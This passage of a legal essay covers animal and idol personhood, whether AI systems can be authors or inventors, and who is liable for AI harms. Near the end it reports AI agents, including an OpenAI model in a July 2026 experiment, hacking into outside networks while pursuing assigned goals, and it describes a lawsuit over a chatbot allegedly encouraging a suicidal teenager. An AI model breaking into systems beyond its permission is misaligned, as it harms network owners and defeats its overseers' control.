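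Wilson thought it irrelevant whether Happy was a person. He asked whether an elephant's confinement could ever be so cruel that a court should review it, and wanted a trial judge to weigh Happy's interest in leaving against the zoo's interest in keeping her. The majority replied that judges would then be deciding where an animal was better off instead of whether its confinement was legal. The majority also cited a New York law that lets judges consider a pet's best interests when its owners divorce, but there the legislature had authorized judges to do so.

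Judge Jenny Rivera, the other dissenter, based the right to liberty on autonomy, so in her view good care would not justify keeping Happy captive. The majority complained that she had not defined autonomy and that the term could cover a great many species. Neither dissenter had a convincing answer about farm animals. They suggested that domestic animals live comfortably with people or are bred for confinement. That may be true of dogs, but it is hard to believe of pigs kept in crates.

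In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court unanimously rejected the same group's petition for five elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs. The judges held that the state's habeas corpus law applies only to persons and that an elephant is not a person.

Some Latin American judges have decided differently. In 2016 a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a chimpanzee who lived alone in the city's zoo, and called her a non-human subject of rights. Cecilia moved to a sanctuary in Brazil the next year.

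Ecuador's Constitutional Court ruled in 2022 that wild animals have rights of their own, in a case about a woolly monkey named Estrellita. A librarian had kept her at home for eighteen years until the authorities took her to a zoo, where she died within weeks. The librarian, not yet knowing that she had died, asked for habeas corpus to get her back. Ecuador's constitution has recognised rights of nature since 2008, which gave the judges a legal basis that New York's judges lacked.

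### Must a claimant be able to owe duties?

The New York Court of Appeals also argued that legal personhood often goes with the ability to bear duties. Unlike elephants, companies pay taxes, obey regulations and can be held to contracts.

Judge Eugene Fahey pointed out in 2018, in an opinion about two captive chimpanzees, that babies and comatose adults cannot keep a contract either, and that nobody would think it improper to seek habeas corpus for an infant. The majority in the case of Happy, an elephant, answered that animals can be held legally accountable "neither individually nor collectively". On this reasoning, babies differ from elephants because babies belong to a species whose members can bear duties.

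This answer covers babies, but it makes one individual's rights depend on what others in a group can do, and somebody has to choose the group. If the group were mammals, Happy would qualify too, because some mammals bear legal duties. A defender of the majority can say that the human group is not arbitrary, because babies grow up and any adult may one day be incapacitated, so everyone who bears duties has reason to protect those who cannot. That is a good reason to give babies rights, but it is weaker for a child who will never be able to bear duties, and it doesn't explain why humans may not extend a right to anyone else. As Wilson puts it, the argument confuses those who can confer rights with those who can hold them.

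The majority's premise that rights depend on bearing duties does not fit the other cases well. An idol cannot act, alone or with others, yet an Indian idol can owe income tax because its shebait pays it. A trustee with money set aside for an elephant could pay her bills in the same way. Bearing duties is also not enough to secure habeas corpus. The majority noted that a company cannot get it because a company has no body to detain. American law before the Civil War punished enslaved people for crimes while denying them most rights.

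The majority in Happy's case might say that an idol, like a company, is a device for human purposes. The Supreme Court of India similarly holds that natural persons ultimately receive the benefits of an artificial person's rights. That would distinguish idols from elephants without mentioning duties, because Happy's right to leave the zoo would have mainly benefited Happy. The majority's practical objections are stronger than its argument from duties, especially the objection that nobody had offered a clear way to decide which species qualify and who may sue for them.

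### Who speaks for the claimant?

The Privy Council wanted a disinterested person to represent the Mullicks' idol, whereas American federal courts want a next friend to have a significant relationship with the claimant. Few people meet both tests, because those who know an idol or an elephant well tend to have an interest in the outcome.

According to the International Business Times, the Ayodhya judgment in India gives a lawfully appointed shebait, or manager, the exclusive right to sue on an idol's behalf. If the shebait neglects the idol or acts against it, anyone with an interest in the endowment may sue instead. If an opponent questions that person's good faith, the court must examine it. The exception is necessary because, according to a judgment in the online library Indian Kanoon, nobody can expect a shebait to sue himself.

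People with other motives can also use such an exception. In October 1933, in a case that Indian Kanoon reproduces, creditors of a Bengali family were about to have a mortgaged property sold. Two days before the sale, a daughter of one of the debtors went to court as next friend of an idol and asked for a ruling on the deeds that had dedicated property to it. Her motives may have been religious, but if the property belonged to the idol, the creditors probably could not sell it to recover her father's debts.

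Rivals can also fight over who serves as a deity's next friend. In a suit over a mosque at Mathura, on land that Hindu claimants regard as the birthplace of Krishna, Kaushal Kishore Thakur represented the deity as a member of a religious trust. The trust expelled him in October 2023. *Shri Bhagwan Shrikrishna Lala Virajman vs. U.P. Sunni Central Waqf Board* (2025) records the argument that he could therefore no longer speak for Krishna. The trust's president, who had signed the expulsion resolution, was also the lawyer for another claimant in the same suit. If losing membership is enough to remove a deity's next friend, whoever runs the trust also controls the deity's case.

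A judge can ask whether a shebait is keeping up the worship for which the donor gave the land, but an animal has no founding document against which to judge those who speak for it. In Happy's case, the campaigners' experts described how intelligent elephants are but did not discuss her own circumstances. The zoo's chief veterinarian said that moving her would cause her "substantial stress" and endanger her health. Both sides had interests of their own, since the vet worked for the organisation that was holding Happy and the campaigners wanted a precedent, much as PETA did when it sued on Naruto's behalf. The case ended before a trial, so no judge had to decide which side was right about what was good for Happy.

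In Ecuador, the court found that the woman asking for the monkey's return had violated its rights by keeping it away from its natural habitat for eighteen years. She had probably loved it, and she knew it better than anyone else did. The court found that the authorities had also violated its rights, by taking it away without considering its individual needs.

New Zealand put representatives of the two rival sides into one office. A legislature could do something similar for captive elephants, with one guardian nominated by zoos and another by animal-welfare groups. If the guardians disagreed about whether to move an elephant, someone else would have to decide, and a disinterested outsider, as in the Privy Council case, would be a reasonable choice.

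## AI systems named as authors and inventors

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist from Missouri, has asked courts and government offices around the world to name his AI systems as authors and inventors. Unlike the people who sued on behalf of elephants and rivers, he has sought the resulting rights for himself.

In 2019 Stephen Thaler applied to register a US copyright in *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture of railway tracks among flowering plants. He listed the "Creativity Machine", a system he had built, as the author and himself as the owner. He described the picture on the form as "Created autonomously by machine". The US Copyright Office refused the application because no human had created the picture.

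Thaler accepted that description of the facts but told the Office that the human-authorship requirement was unconstitutional, and that judgments "from the Gilded Age" could not settle how the law should treat computers. He also claimed that the picture was a work made for hire. The Office's Review Board replied that he had no contract with the machine.

In court, Thaler argued for the first time that he had instructed and directed the machine himself. That argument would have made the case about how much a human must contribute. The trial judge ruled in 2023 that he had raised it too late, after basing his whole application on the opposite claim. His opening brief on appeal gave the argument a single sentence, and the D.C. Circuit refused to consider it. The judges held in March 2025 that a work can have copyright only if a human being authored it in the first instance, but they did not decide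 whether Thaler was the author of this one.

The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. The refusal was not a ruling on the merits and set no precedent, so another federal appeals court could still disagree with the D.C. Circuit. *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), a note by the law firm Faegre Drinker, calls the question of machine authorship apparently settled. That is fair as a prediction, since no American court has accepted a machine as an author.

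### Seven clues in the Copyright Act

The Copyright Act does not define "author". The D.C. Circuit found seven attributes of an author implied in other parts of the Act, and said that machines lack all of them. The table applies these attributes to two kinds of author that the court mentioned: companies, and married women in the nineteenth century, when coverture put much of a wife's property under her husband's control.

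| What the Act assumes about an author | A company | A married woman under coverture | What would have to change for a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can own property | Yes | Often not | The law |
| Has a lifespan | No, so the Act sets a fixed term | Yes | The law |
| May leave a spouse or children | No | Yes | The law |
| Can sign a transfer | Yes, through an agent | Usually not with binding effect | The law |
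| Has a nationality or domicile | Yes | Yes, though her domicile followed her husband's | The law |
| Has intentions | Only by attribution | Yes | The machine, or the law |
| Is not a tool | Yes | Yes | The Act's wording |

The D.C. Circuit had reasoned that copyright belongs first to the author, so anything that cannot own property cannot be an author. But in 1892 the Supreme Court had recognised a Mrs. Terhune as the author of her book although, as a married woman, she could not own its copyright. The D.C. Circuit therefore said that none of the seven clues it had cited was a necessary condition of authorship, and that it was relying on all of them together.

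Coverture also allowed one person to be the author and another the owner, roughly as Thaler had listed them on his form. But marriage law gave a husband control of his wife's property, and no American rule gives the owner of a machine the copyright in what it produces, though a legislature could create one.

Several of the other clues are weaker than they look. The Act already sets a fixed term for works whose authors do not die. When an author leaves no family, an executor or trustee can exercise the rights that relatives would have had. The nationality provision the court cited protects unpublished works whatever the author's nationality, so it is poor evidence that an author needs one. Software can already attach a digital signature to a contract, but there is no legal rule that would make the signature binding.

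Intention is different because the court's statement that machines "lack minds and do not intend anything" is a claim about machines themselves, and it could become false without Congress changing the law. The court drew on the definition of a joint work, whose authors must intend to merge their contributions, which is weak evidence about an author working alone. A legislature could also attribute intention by statute, as the Delaware draft would for companies run by AI agents.

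A far more capable machine would therefore still fail on most of the clues, while Congress could make Thaler's machine an author by amending the Act. The court can reply that it was asking what Congress meant in 1976, and the clues are good evidence that Congress wasn't thinking of machines. But the seven clues are not all independent. The provisions on property, signatures and domicile suggest only that an author is a legal person, which a company is. The provisions on lifespan and heirs do point to human beings, and Congress had to make exceptions to both for companies. The Copyright Office's 1973 rule is better evidence, because it explicitly required a human author three years before Congress passed the Act.

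### "Considered the author"

Like PETA, Thaler pointed out that American law treats companies as authors. The D.C. Circuit answered that an employer is only "considered the author" of an employee's work. The court reasoned that the word "considered" lets the rights pass instantly from the human creator to the employer, and that Congress was careful never to call a non-human simply an "author".

The word "considered" can't support all of that, because the same sentence also covers human employers. If a portrait photographer's assistant takes a picture on the job, the law considers the photographer its author, though both are human. The word refers to someone who did not make the work, whether or not they are human. The Act of 1909 had counted employers as authors without using it.

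The court did not need this argument to reject Thaler's claim, because it also held that the human-authorship requirement applies to works made for hire. A human employee must therefore have created the work before an employer can be deemed its author.

The D.C. Circuit's use of earlier cases is also uneven. The court wrote that the Ninth Circuit had "strongly implied" a human-authorship rule in *Urantia*, the case of the book attributed to celestial beings, by requiring a "worldly entity". That requirement would not exclude a macaque or a computer. The Ninth Circuit's other phrase, "some element of human creativity", would have been better support.

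The court also cited *Naruto* as deciding that an author cannot be an animal, a question that the Ninth Circuit had left open.

In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, wrote that authors "must be human", but nobody in the case had claimed that a non-human was an author. The claimant, Chapman Kelley, was an artist who had planted a wildflower garden in a public park. He lost because the garden kept changing and nature determined its appearance more than he did.

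In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a later case, government lawyers wrote that appeals courts had consistently refused copyright to "non-human authors, including animals, nature, and divine spirits". That is misleading about *Urantia*, in which the Ninth Circuit upheld the book's copyright.

Thaler also made the policy argument that the rule would discourage people from making creative machines. The D.C. Circuit replied that people can still own what they create with AI's help, and that the machines themselves do not respond to economic incentives. It conceded that future machines might, giving the example of Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and said that Congress and the Copyright Office would have "time enough" to deal with such cases. But the court read the human-authorship requirement as part of the Copyright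 Act, so only Congress, not the Office, could remove it.

### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

Most people who make pictures with AI want to be named as the author themselves. Jason Allen won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022 with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which he made with Midjourney, a program that generates pictures from written descriptions called prompts. That September he applied to register the picture and named himself as its only author. He did not mention AI, but the Copyright Office learned from news coverage that he had used it.

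Allen told the Office that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney produced four pictures. He chose one and asked for variations until he had a picture he found acceptable. He then enlarged it and corrected flaws in Photoshop. The Office offered to consider registering his own changes if he disclaimed the rest in a brief statement on the form. He refused, and sued in September 2024.

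Allen argues that using Midjourney is no different from using a camera, and relies on the Supreme Court's decision about Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde. The Office had set out its general policy in a January 2025 report. It concluded that, with the tools then generally available, prompts alone did not give a person enough control to be the author of the result. A person could still have copyright in:

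- their own work, such as a drawing they fed into the program, if it remains perceptible in the result
- a creative selection or arrangement of AI-generated material
- creative changes to that material

The report also recommended against a new right for purely AI-generated work.

In the January 2026 brief, the U.S. Copyright Office compared Allen to a collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one. The collector supplies ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. To show how little a prompt determines the resulting image, the Office pointed to twelve pictures Midjourney had made from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher". All were green pitchers shaped like owls, but their shapes, shades and eyes differed. Another user had asked for a happy white bunny with low ears and got several with high ears, one with an ear missing, and at least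 one that looked unhappy.

The number of prompts is weaker evidence of authorship than Allen suggests. Someone who rewrites a description 624 times, learning what each phrase does, may decide much of the picture, but asking for 624 pictures and keeping the best is mostly selection. The Copyright Office saw no sign that the first 623 prompts had affected how Midjourney processed the last.

Allen could have strengthened his case by producing the prompts. He declined, saying it would be like explaining a magic trick, and described them only in general terms such as style, tone and composition. The Office noted that he had not claimed to have specified the number of figures, their dresses or the position of the lights. Sarony had decided details of that kind before his photograph was taken.

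Allen might prefer a comparison with Zapruder, who posed nobody but chose where to stand and where to point his camera. Those choices fixed how the street and the motorcade would appear in the frame, whereas a prompt that asks for a grand hall in a Renaissance style leaves the viewpoint and most of the hall's contents to the program.

When a collector commissions a painting without being its author, the painter is the author, whereas the Office considers the picture Midjourney produced to have no author at all. The Office may be right, but the comparison with a commissioned painting doesn't establish that. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with the 1978 CONTU report, which the D.C. Circuit quoted with approval and which states that a computer does only what a human directs it to do. If that were true of Midjourney, Allen would have directed every dress and lamp, and the Office's case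 against him would fail.

The brief sets aside the newer image models, released from early 2025, that let people revise a picture step by step in plain English. Someone who tells a program to move a lamp left and make one dress green, and gets exactly that, has made choices much like Sarony's. A ruling against Allen might therefore have little bearing on people using today's tools.

McBrayer, a law firm, had expected a decision in *Allen v. Perlmutter* in the second or third quarter of 2026. On 28 May, Faegre Drinker described the case as still pending. The latest entry in Law360's running record of the case, dated 20 January 2026, reports the Copyright Office's brief.

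### A portrait in Beijing

A Chinese court ruled for the user on broadly similar facts. A man named Li used Stable Diffusion, another image generator, to make a portrait of a young woman, and posted it online. A blogger named Liu took it to illustrate a poem. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court held that Li was the picture's author and ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about $70.

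The court reasoned that Li had chosen and ordered the prompts, set the program's parameters and adjusted both after seeing the first results. It ruled out the program as an author because the program was not a legal person, and the developers because they had made no choices about this picture. It observed that cameras had also replaced work that people once did by hand.

Li had better evidence than Allen, because he could show his prompts and settings and how the picture changed when he altered them. Stable Diffusion starts from random visual noise, but the user can fix the seed, the number that determines the noise. The same seed, prompt and settings give essentially the same picture, so a user can change one phrase and see what difference it makes. This answers only part of the US Copyright Office's argument about randomness, since someone can repeat an accident without having chosen what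 it looks like.

*Li v. Liu* is a trial court's decision, and other Chinese courts have been less willing to protect AI-generated images. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang rejected a designer's claim to AI-generated pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs, partly because she could not document how she had produced them.

### DABUS and the patent offices

Thaler's patent applications name a different system, DABUS, as the inventor of a fractal-shaped food container and a light-emitting emergency beacon. According to ThePrint, he has sought patents in 18 jurisdictions, and only South Africa has clearly granted one, in 2021. South Africa's patent office checks an application's paperwork but not whether it deserves a patent, so the grant is weak evidence that South African law accepts machine inventors.

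American patent law defines an inventor as an "individual". In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, held that "individual" means a human being. The case was easier than the copyright case because Congress had defined "inventor".

The UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in 2023. Thaler had argued that he was entitled to the patents anyway because he owned DABUS. He relied on accession, the doctrine under which the owner of a cow also owns its calves. The judges held that the doctrine concerns physical property and does not apply to inventions. They also said the result might well have been different if he had claimed to be the inventor and called DABUS a sophisticated tool.

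Thaler won at first in Australia. Justice Jonathan Beach reasoned in 2021 that "inventor" is an agent noun, like "dishwasher", and can describe a thing as well as a person. Five appeal judges unanimously reversed him in 2022 because the Australian statute requires the right to a patent to begin with a human inventor. They added that nobody had explored whether these inventions had a human inventor. The case had proceeded on the agreed basis that DABUS was the inventor, so the court made no finding on that point.

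In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that only a human can be an inventor, but it accepted a form that named Thaler as the inventor and stated that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. A human contribution that had significantly influenced the result was enough. This compromise gave the patent a human inventor from whom the rights could come, while still disclosing the machine's role.

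### The same picture in India

In 2022 Thaler applied in India to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named DABUS as the author, although his American application had named the Creativity Machine. The Indian application had been pending for almost four years when the Delhi High Court told the Copyright Office in April 2026 to decide it within eight weeks. The Office issued its decision on 31 August.

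Indian law, much like Britain's section 9(3), defines the author of a computer-generated work as "the person who causes the ...". In the Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026), Registrar Unnat Pandit held that the picture was original, that DABUS could not be its author, and that Thaler was the person who had caused it to be created.

Pandit thought that an author had to have a connection with the particular work, so owning or designing a system did not make someone the author of everything it produced. Thaler had taken the photographs on which he trained DABUS, chosen the thesaurus entries and sentences, written descriptions linking the words to the pictures, and started the process. By that reasoning, a biologist who had studied the leopard's tracks before positioning her camera would have a stronger claim to authorship than one who had merely bought the camera.

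The ruling also suggests how a work can be original under the British provision if no human was creative in making it. Pandit looked for originality in the picture itself. Its forms and colours were not copied from any identified work, and their arrangement was not inevitable. He then asked separately who the author was. This makes the provision workable, but it loosens the link between originality and the author's own skill, which courts have usually looked for.

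Thaler had compared DABUS with film companies, which Indian law can treat as authors, and with deities, which act through a shebait or next friend. Pandit answered that "legal personality precedes representation". Indian law had recognised companies and idols as persons before anyone could act for them, but it had not recognised DABUS as one. During the proceedings Thaler conceded that DABUS could not own property or transfer a copyright, and said he wanted only an accurate record of where the picture came from.

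At a hearing in June, the Indian Copyright Office invited Thaler to name himself as the author. He declined, so the office rejected his application. In the United States, he had claimed to be the author, but too late for the courts to consider it. He has appealed the Indian decision to the Delhi High Court, which will next hear the case in March 2027 (Thyagarajan, *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author*).

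India's copyright office had earlier registered an AI tool called RAGHAV as the co-author of a picture with Ankit Sahni, a lawyer who later represented Thaler, but it then reversed its decision. *Who owns the machine's imagination?* (Mishra, 2026) says that the office withdrew only the tool's status as co-author, while Asia IP's *Delhi High Court to Copyright Office* says that it withdrew the registration.

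### Whose name goes on a proof?

A similar question arises in mathematics, though little copyright is at stake. If an AI model finds a new proof, one AI company might list its model as the paper's author, while another might list itself.

Copyright covers the wording of a paper, not the theorem or the ideas in its proof, which anyone may use. Listing a model as the author gives the model no rights. If a model wrote the whole text and no human contributed any expression, then on the D.C. Circuit's reading the text has no American copyright, no matter who signs it. Under the work-made-for-hire rule, a company that signs the paper can be deemed the author only of what humans wrote for it.

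Academic credit serves other purposes. Readers use it to see who found the argument and who will answer for mistakes, and universities use it to help decide whom to hire. Listing the model shows readers what found the proof. A company's signature gives them an organisation to hold responsible but does not show whether a person or a program had the idea. Naming the model as the source and a person or company as responsible would give readers both pieces of information.

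Thaler told the Indian Registrar that naming a human as the author would credit that person with a picture he had not made and might not have had the skill to make. A mathematics journal could address that concern with a line in the paper. A copyright register is less flexible because people use it to find out who can give them permission to use a work. Pandit left open whether Thaler could ask for a neutral note saying that DABUS had generated the picture, as long as the author's box named someone who could own the picture.

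## Who answers for what an AI system does

When a court decides that an AI-generated picture has no author, anyone may copy it, and usually only the applicant is worse off. But when an AI system causes harm, somebody has already lost money or been hurt, and the victim bears the loss if the law makes nobody responsible.

An AI system has no money, so courts have looked for a person or company to pay. Lawyers can treat the system as its user's tool, as an agent that binds the person or company it acts for (the principal), as a defective product, or as a thing that is itself liable up to its value, like a ship.

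| Model | What the claimant must show | Who pays | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The defendant used the system and, for most injuries, was careless | The user | The loss |
| Agent | The agent acted for the principal, with authority and subject to its control | The principal, and sometimes the agent too | The loss |
| Defective product | The product had a defect, which caused the harm | The manufacturer, and sometimes an importer or seller | The loss |
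| Liable thing | The thing did the harm | The thing's owner, by losing it | The thing's value |

The models can overlap. If scheduling software wrongly cancels an operation, the patient might sue the hospital for using it carelessly and the manufacturer for selling it with a defect.

The AI industry uses "agent" to mean a system that carries out tasks on its own, but in law an agent is a person or a company. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that American judges often rely on, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it and can be neither a principal nor an agent.

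### Contracts that nobody read

American contract statutes use the confusing phrase "electronic agent". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, applies it to a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without human review. Two such programs can make a binding contract even if nobody knew about it or read the terms. A similar rule in a federal statute of 2000 applies only if the law attributes the program's act to the person who would be bound.

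Statutes on "electronic agents" treat them as tools, despite the name. The official comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act explain that people answer for the results of their tools because a tool has no will of its own. The comments also recognize that programs might one day act autonomously, and leave judges to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" if that happens.

The uniform act lets a person who mistypes an order cancel it in some circumstances. If the program makes the error, the ordinary law of mistake applies, which depends heavily on what each side knew. This was difficult to apply in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), because two programs had made the contracts without anyone monitoring them.

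Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own program placed most of the offers there. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update that program, which stopped placing new orders. Six days later, so few offers were left that the exchange's software miscalculated the finances of two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. The seller, a trading firm called B2C2, sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin in 13 trades. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

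Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had written its software to use a price of 10 bitcoin whenever it lacked the market data to calculate one. Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 had known this. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over.

The majority held that a court should examine the programmer's state of mind from when the program was written until the contract was made. It limited this rule to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. It then asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The contracts therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its agreement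 with B2C2 by cancelling them.

Critics had objected that no programmer can know about a mistake that has not happened yet. The majority answered that the programmer need only foresee the type of mistake. It also rejected part of Quoine's case for a separate reason, that the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contracts.

Lord Mance, dissenting in Quoine v B2C2, called computers "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades. B2C2 itself thought there had been a system failure, because it emailed Quoine the next morning under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". He would have let Quoine cancel the trades, since nobody suggested that this would harm a third party.

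The majority's test suits this case because Boonen chose the number 10 himself. A system that learns from data could arrive at an absurd price that no human chose, and a court might find that its developers had no thoughts about the price to examine. The trial judge had expected the law to develop for artificial intelligence that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". Mance's test would work better for such a system, since it needs only a human who can read the trades afterwards, but it would also make completed sales less certain. The majority's ruling comes from Singapore's highest court, so lower courts there must follow it for deterministic programs, but it does not settle how the law applies to learning systems.

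### The airline's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot suggested Moffatt could apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but employees later said the airline did not allow this. Moffatt claimed the $880 difference, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*.

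British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ruled for Moffatt in February 2024. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. In the best-known passage of the decision, quoted in Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal said the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was only part of the airline's website, and that the airline was as responsible for it as for any other page.

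In *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, an essay published in November, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) writes that Air Canada told the tribunal its chatbot was a separate legal entity. This goes further than the decision, in which the tribunal presented that as where Air Canada's argument led. The argument Air Canada made was weak even when applied to human staff, since employers are commonly responsible for what their employees tell customers.

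The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation. Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* explains that this meant the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt relied on it and lost money. The airline had to pay $812.02 in total. Mondaq adds that the tribunal did not expect customers to check one part of a website against another.

Air Canada was easy to find careless because it apparently offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked or who had built it. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could argue that it took reasonable care. Treating software as a tool therefore does not always make its user pay for an error, though it more readily binds the user to a contract. The decision does not bind any court, but it is hard to imagine a judge finding the airline's argument more persuasive.

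### A software vendor as the employer's agent

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday over its job-screening software, rather than suing the employers that used it. Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used the software and was rejected every time. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and got the rejection less than an hour later.

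American laws against job discrimination apply to employers, and define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants. She saw no difference in the statutes between delegating that job to software and to a person. The alleged agent was Workday, not its software.

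At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that secretly designs its software to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers using it would not know, so they would not have discriminated intentionally. If the law did not cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. The example is convincing, but it concerns a vendor that intends to discriminate. Lin dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination and let him continue with disparate impact, which applies when a practice disadvantages a protected group, whatever anyone intended.

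Control is the difficult part of the agency theory, because an agent normally acts subject to the principal's control and an employer cannot inspect Workday's decision rules. Lin even gave the lack of tight control as a reason for holding vendors responsible, since making only the employer pay might not change what the vendor does. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, answers that the law requires a right of control, not its constant use. Employers can switch off features, audit the results, override a rejection or end the contract. The power to override is good evidence of agency, but the power to end the contract is not, because customers also have it over suppliers that are not their agents, such as electricity companies.

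Chang also argues that changes in federal policy have not weakened the theory. The federal employment regulator withdrew its guidance on AI hiring in January 2025, but the word "agent" comes from the statute and has a meaning in ordinary agency law.

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a low standard at that stage. Fellows's *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (2026) reports that the judge rejected most of Workday's latest objections on 22 June 2026.

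More than 15,000 people have joined the collective action against Workday. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company asked the court to break up the collective and refuse permission for wider class actions. Workday says it is a vendor that made none of the hiring decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people. It also points out that applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison proves little without rejection rates, because most job applications fail anyway. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether Workday was in fact an agent or whether its software discriminated.

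### When the product talks

In 2024 Sewell Setzer, who was 14, died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. Quimbee's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* records the defendants' arguments that the First Amendment protected what the chatbot wrote and that, in any case, they were providing a service, not selling a product.

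In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway in Florida refused to dismiss Garcia's lawsuit against Google and Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions in it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Brittain (2025), in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*, quotes her finding that the companies "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM" are speech. But she left the free speech question open. AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* reports that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", and that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech.

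Her distinction between the app and its ideas will be hard to apply. A missing age check is plainly a feature of the app. A reply that encourages a despairing teenager looks like an expression, but a company's training affects how likely such replies are, so a parent could reasonably call the reply a design defect too.

Garcia's case ended without resolving the question. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January and the court dismissed the suit. The companies also agreed to settle related suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. Conway's order therefore remains a trial judge's ruling on unproven allegations.

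Garcia had argued for strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm even without proof of carelessness. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University quoted in JURIST, thinks courts see the people AI harms but not the many it helps, so strict liability could discourage systems that do more good than harm. This concern is serious for a diagnostic program that misses a few tumours but finds many more than doctors do. But if the program is that useful, its sales should normally cover compensation for the few people it harms.

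The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any business. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to adopt its rules. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a judge can presume a defect or causation once the claimant shows that it is likely. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

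Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use purely for work, and loss of data that they do not use for work at all. A company whose servers an AI system has broken into would have to claim under another law. The Commission proposed a separate directive on carelessness involving AI but withdrew it in 2025.

### Blaming the machine

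In California, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rule comes from AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026.

The statute does not make anyone liable. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else. A developer barred from arguing that the system acted by itself could therefore make a similar argument, that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. This defence seems right for a freak accident, but it should become less persuasive as more developers publish accounts of their systems doing unexpected things.

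Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Connecticut has passed a narrower rule, which since October has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

Schneier complains that AI companies describe a chatbot's output as protected human speech when someone tries to regulate it, and as the machine's own doing when someone is hurt. A company may make both arguments in one lawsuit, much as Frederick Bligh Bond did over the Cleophas script. But Schneier is right that they are hard to reconcile. If every output expresses the company's choices, the company will struggle to explain why it is not responsible for that output.

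### The 2026 break-ins

In July 2026, during what Schneier calls a poorly controlled experiment, an OpenAI model broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He says OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed many other cases of AI agents hacking into outside networks while pursuing their assigned goals. He compares such systems to genies, which grant a wish in a way nobody wanted.

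AI developers call a model's behaviour misaligned when it differs from what they intended. Behaviour can be misaligned whether or not anyone broke the law.

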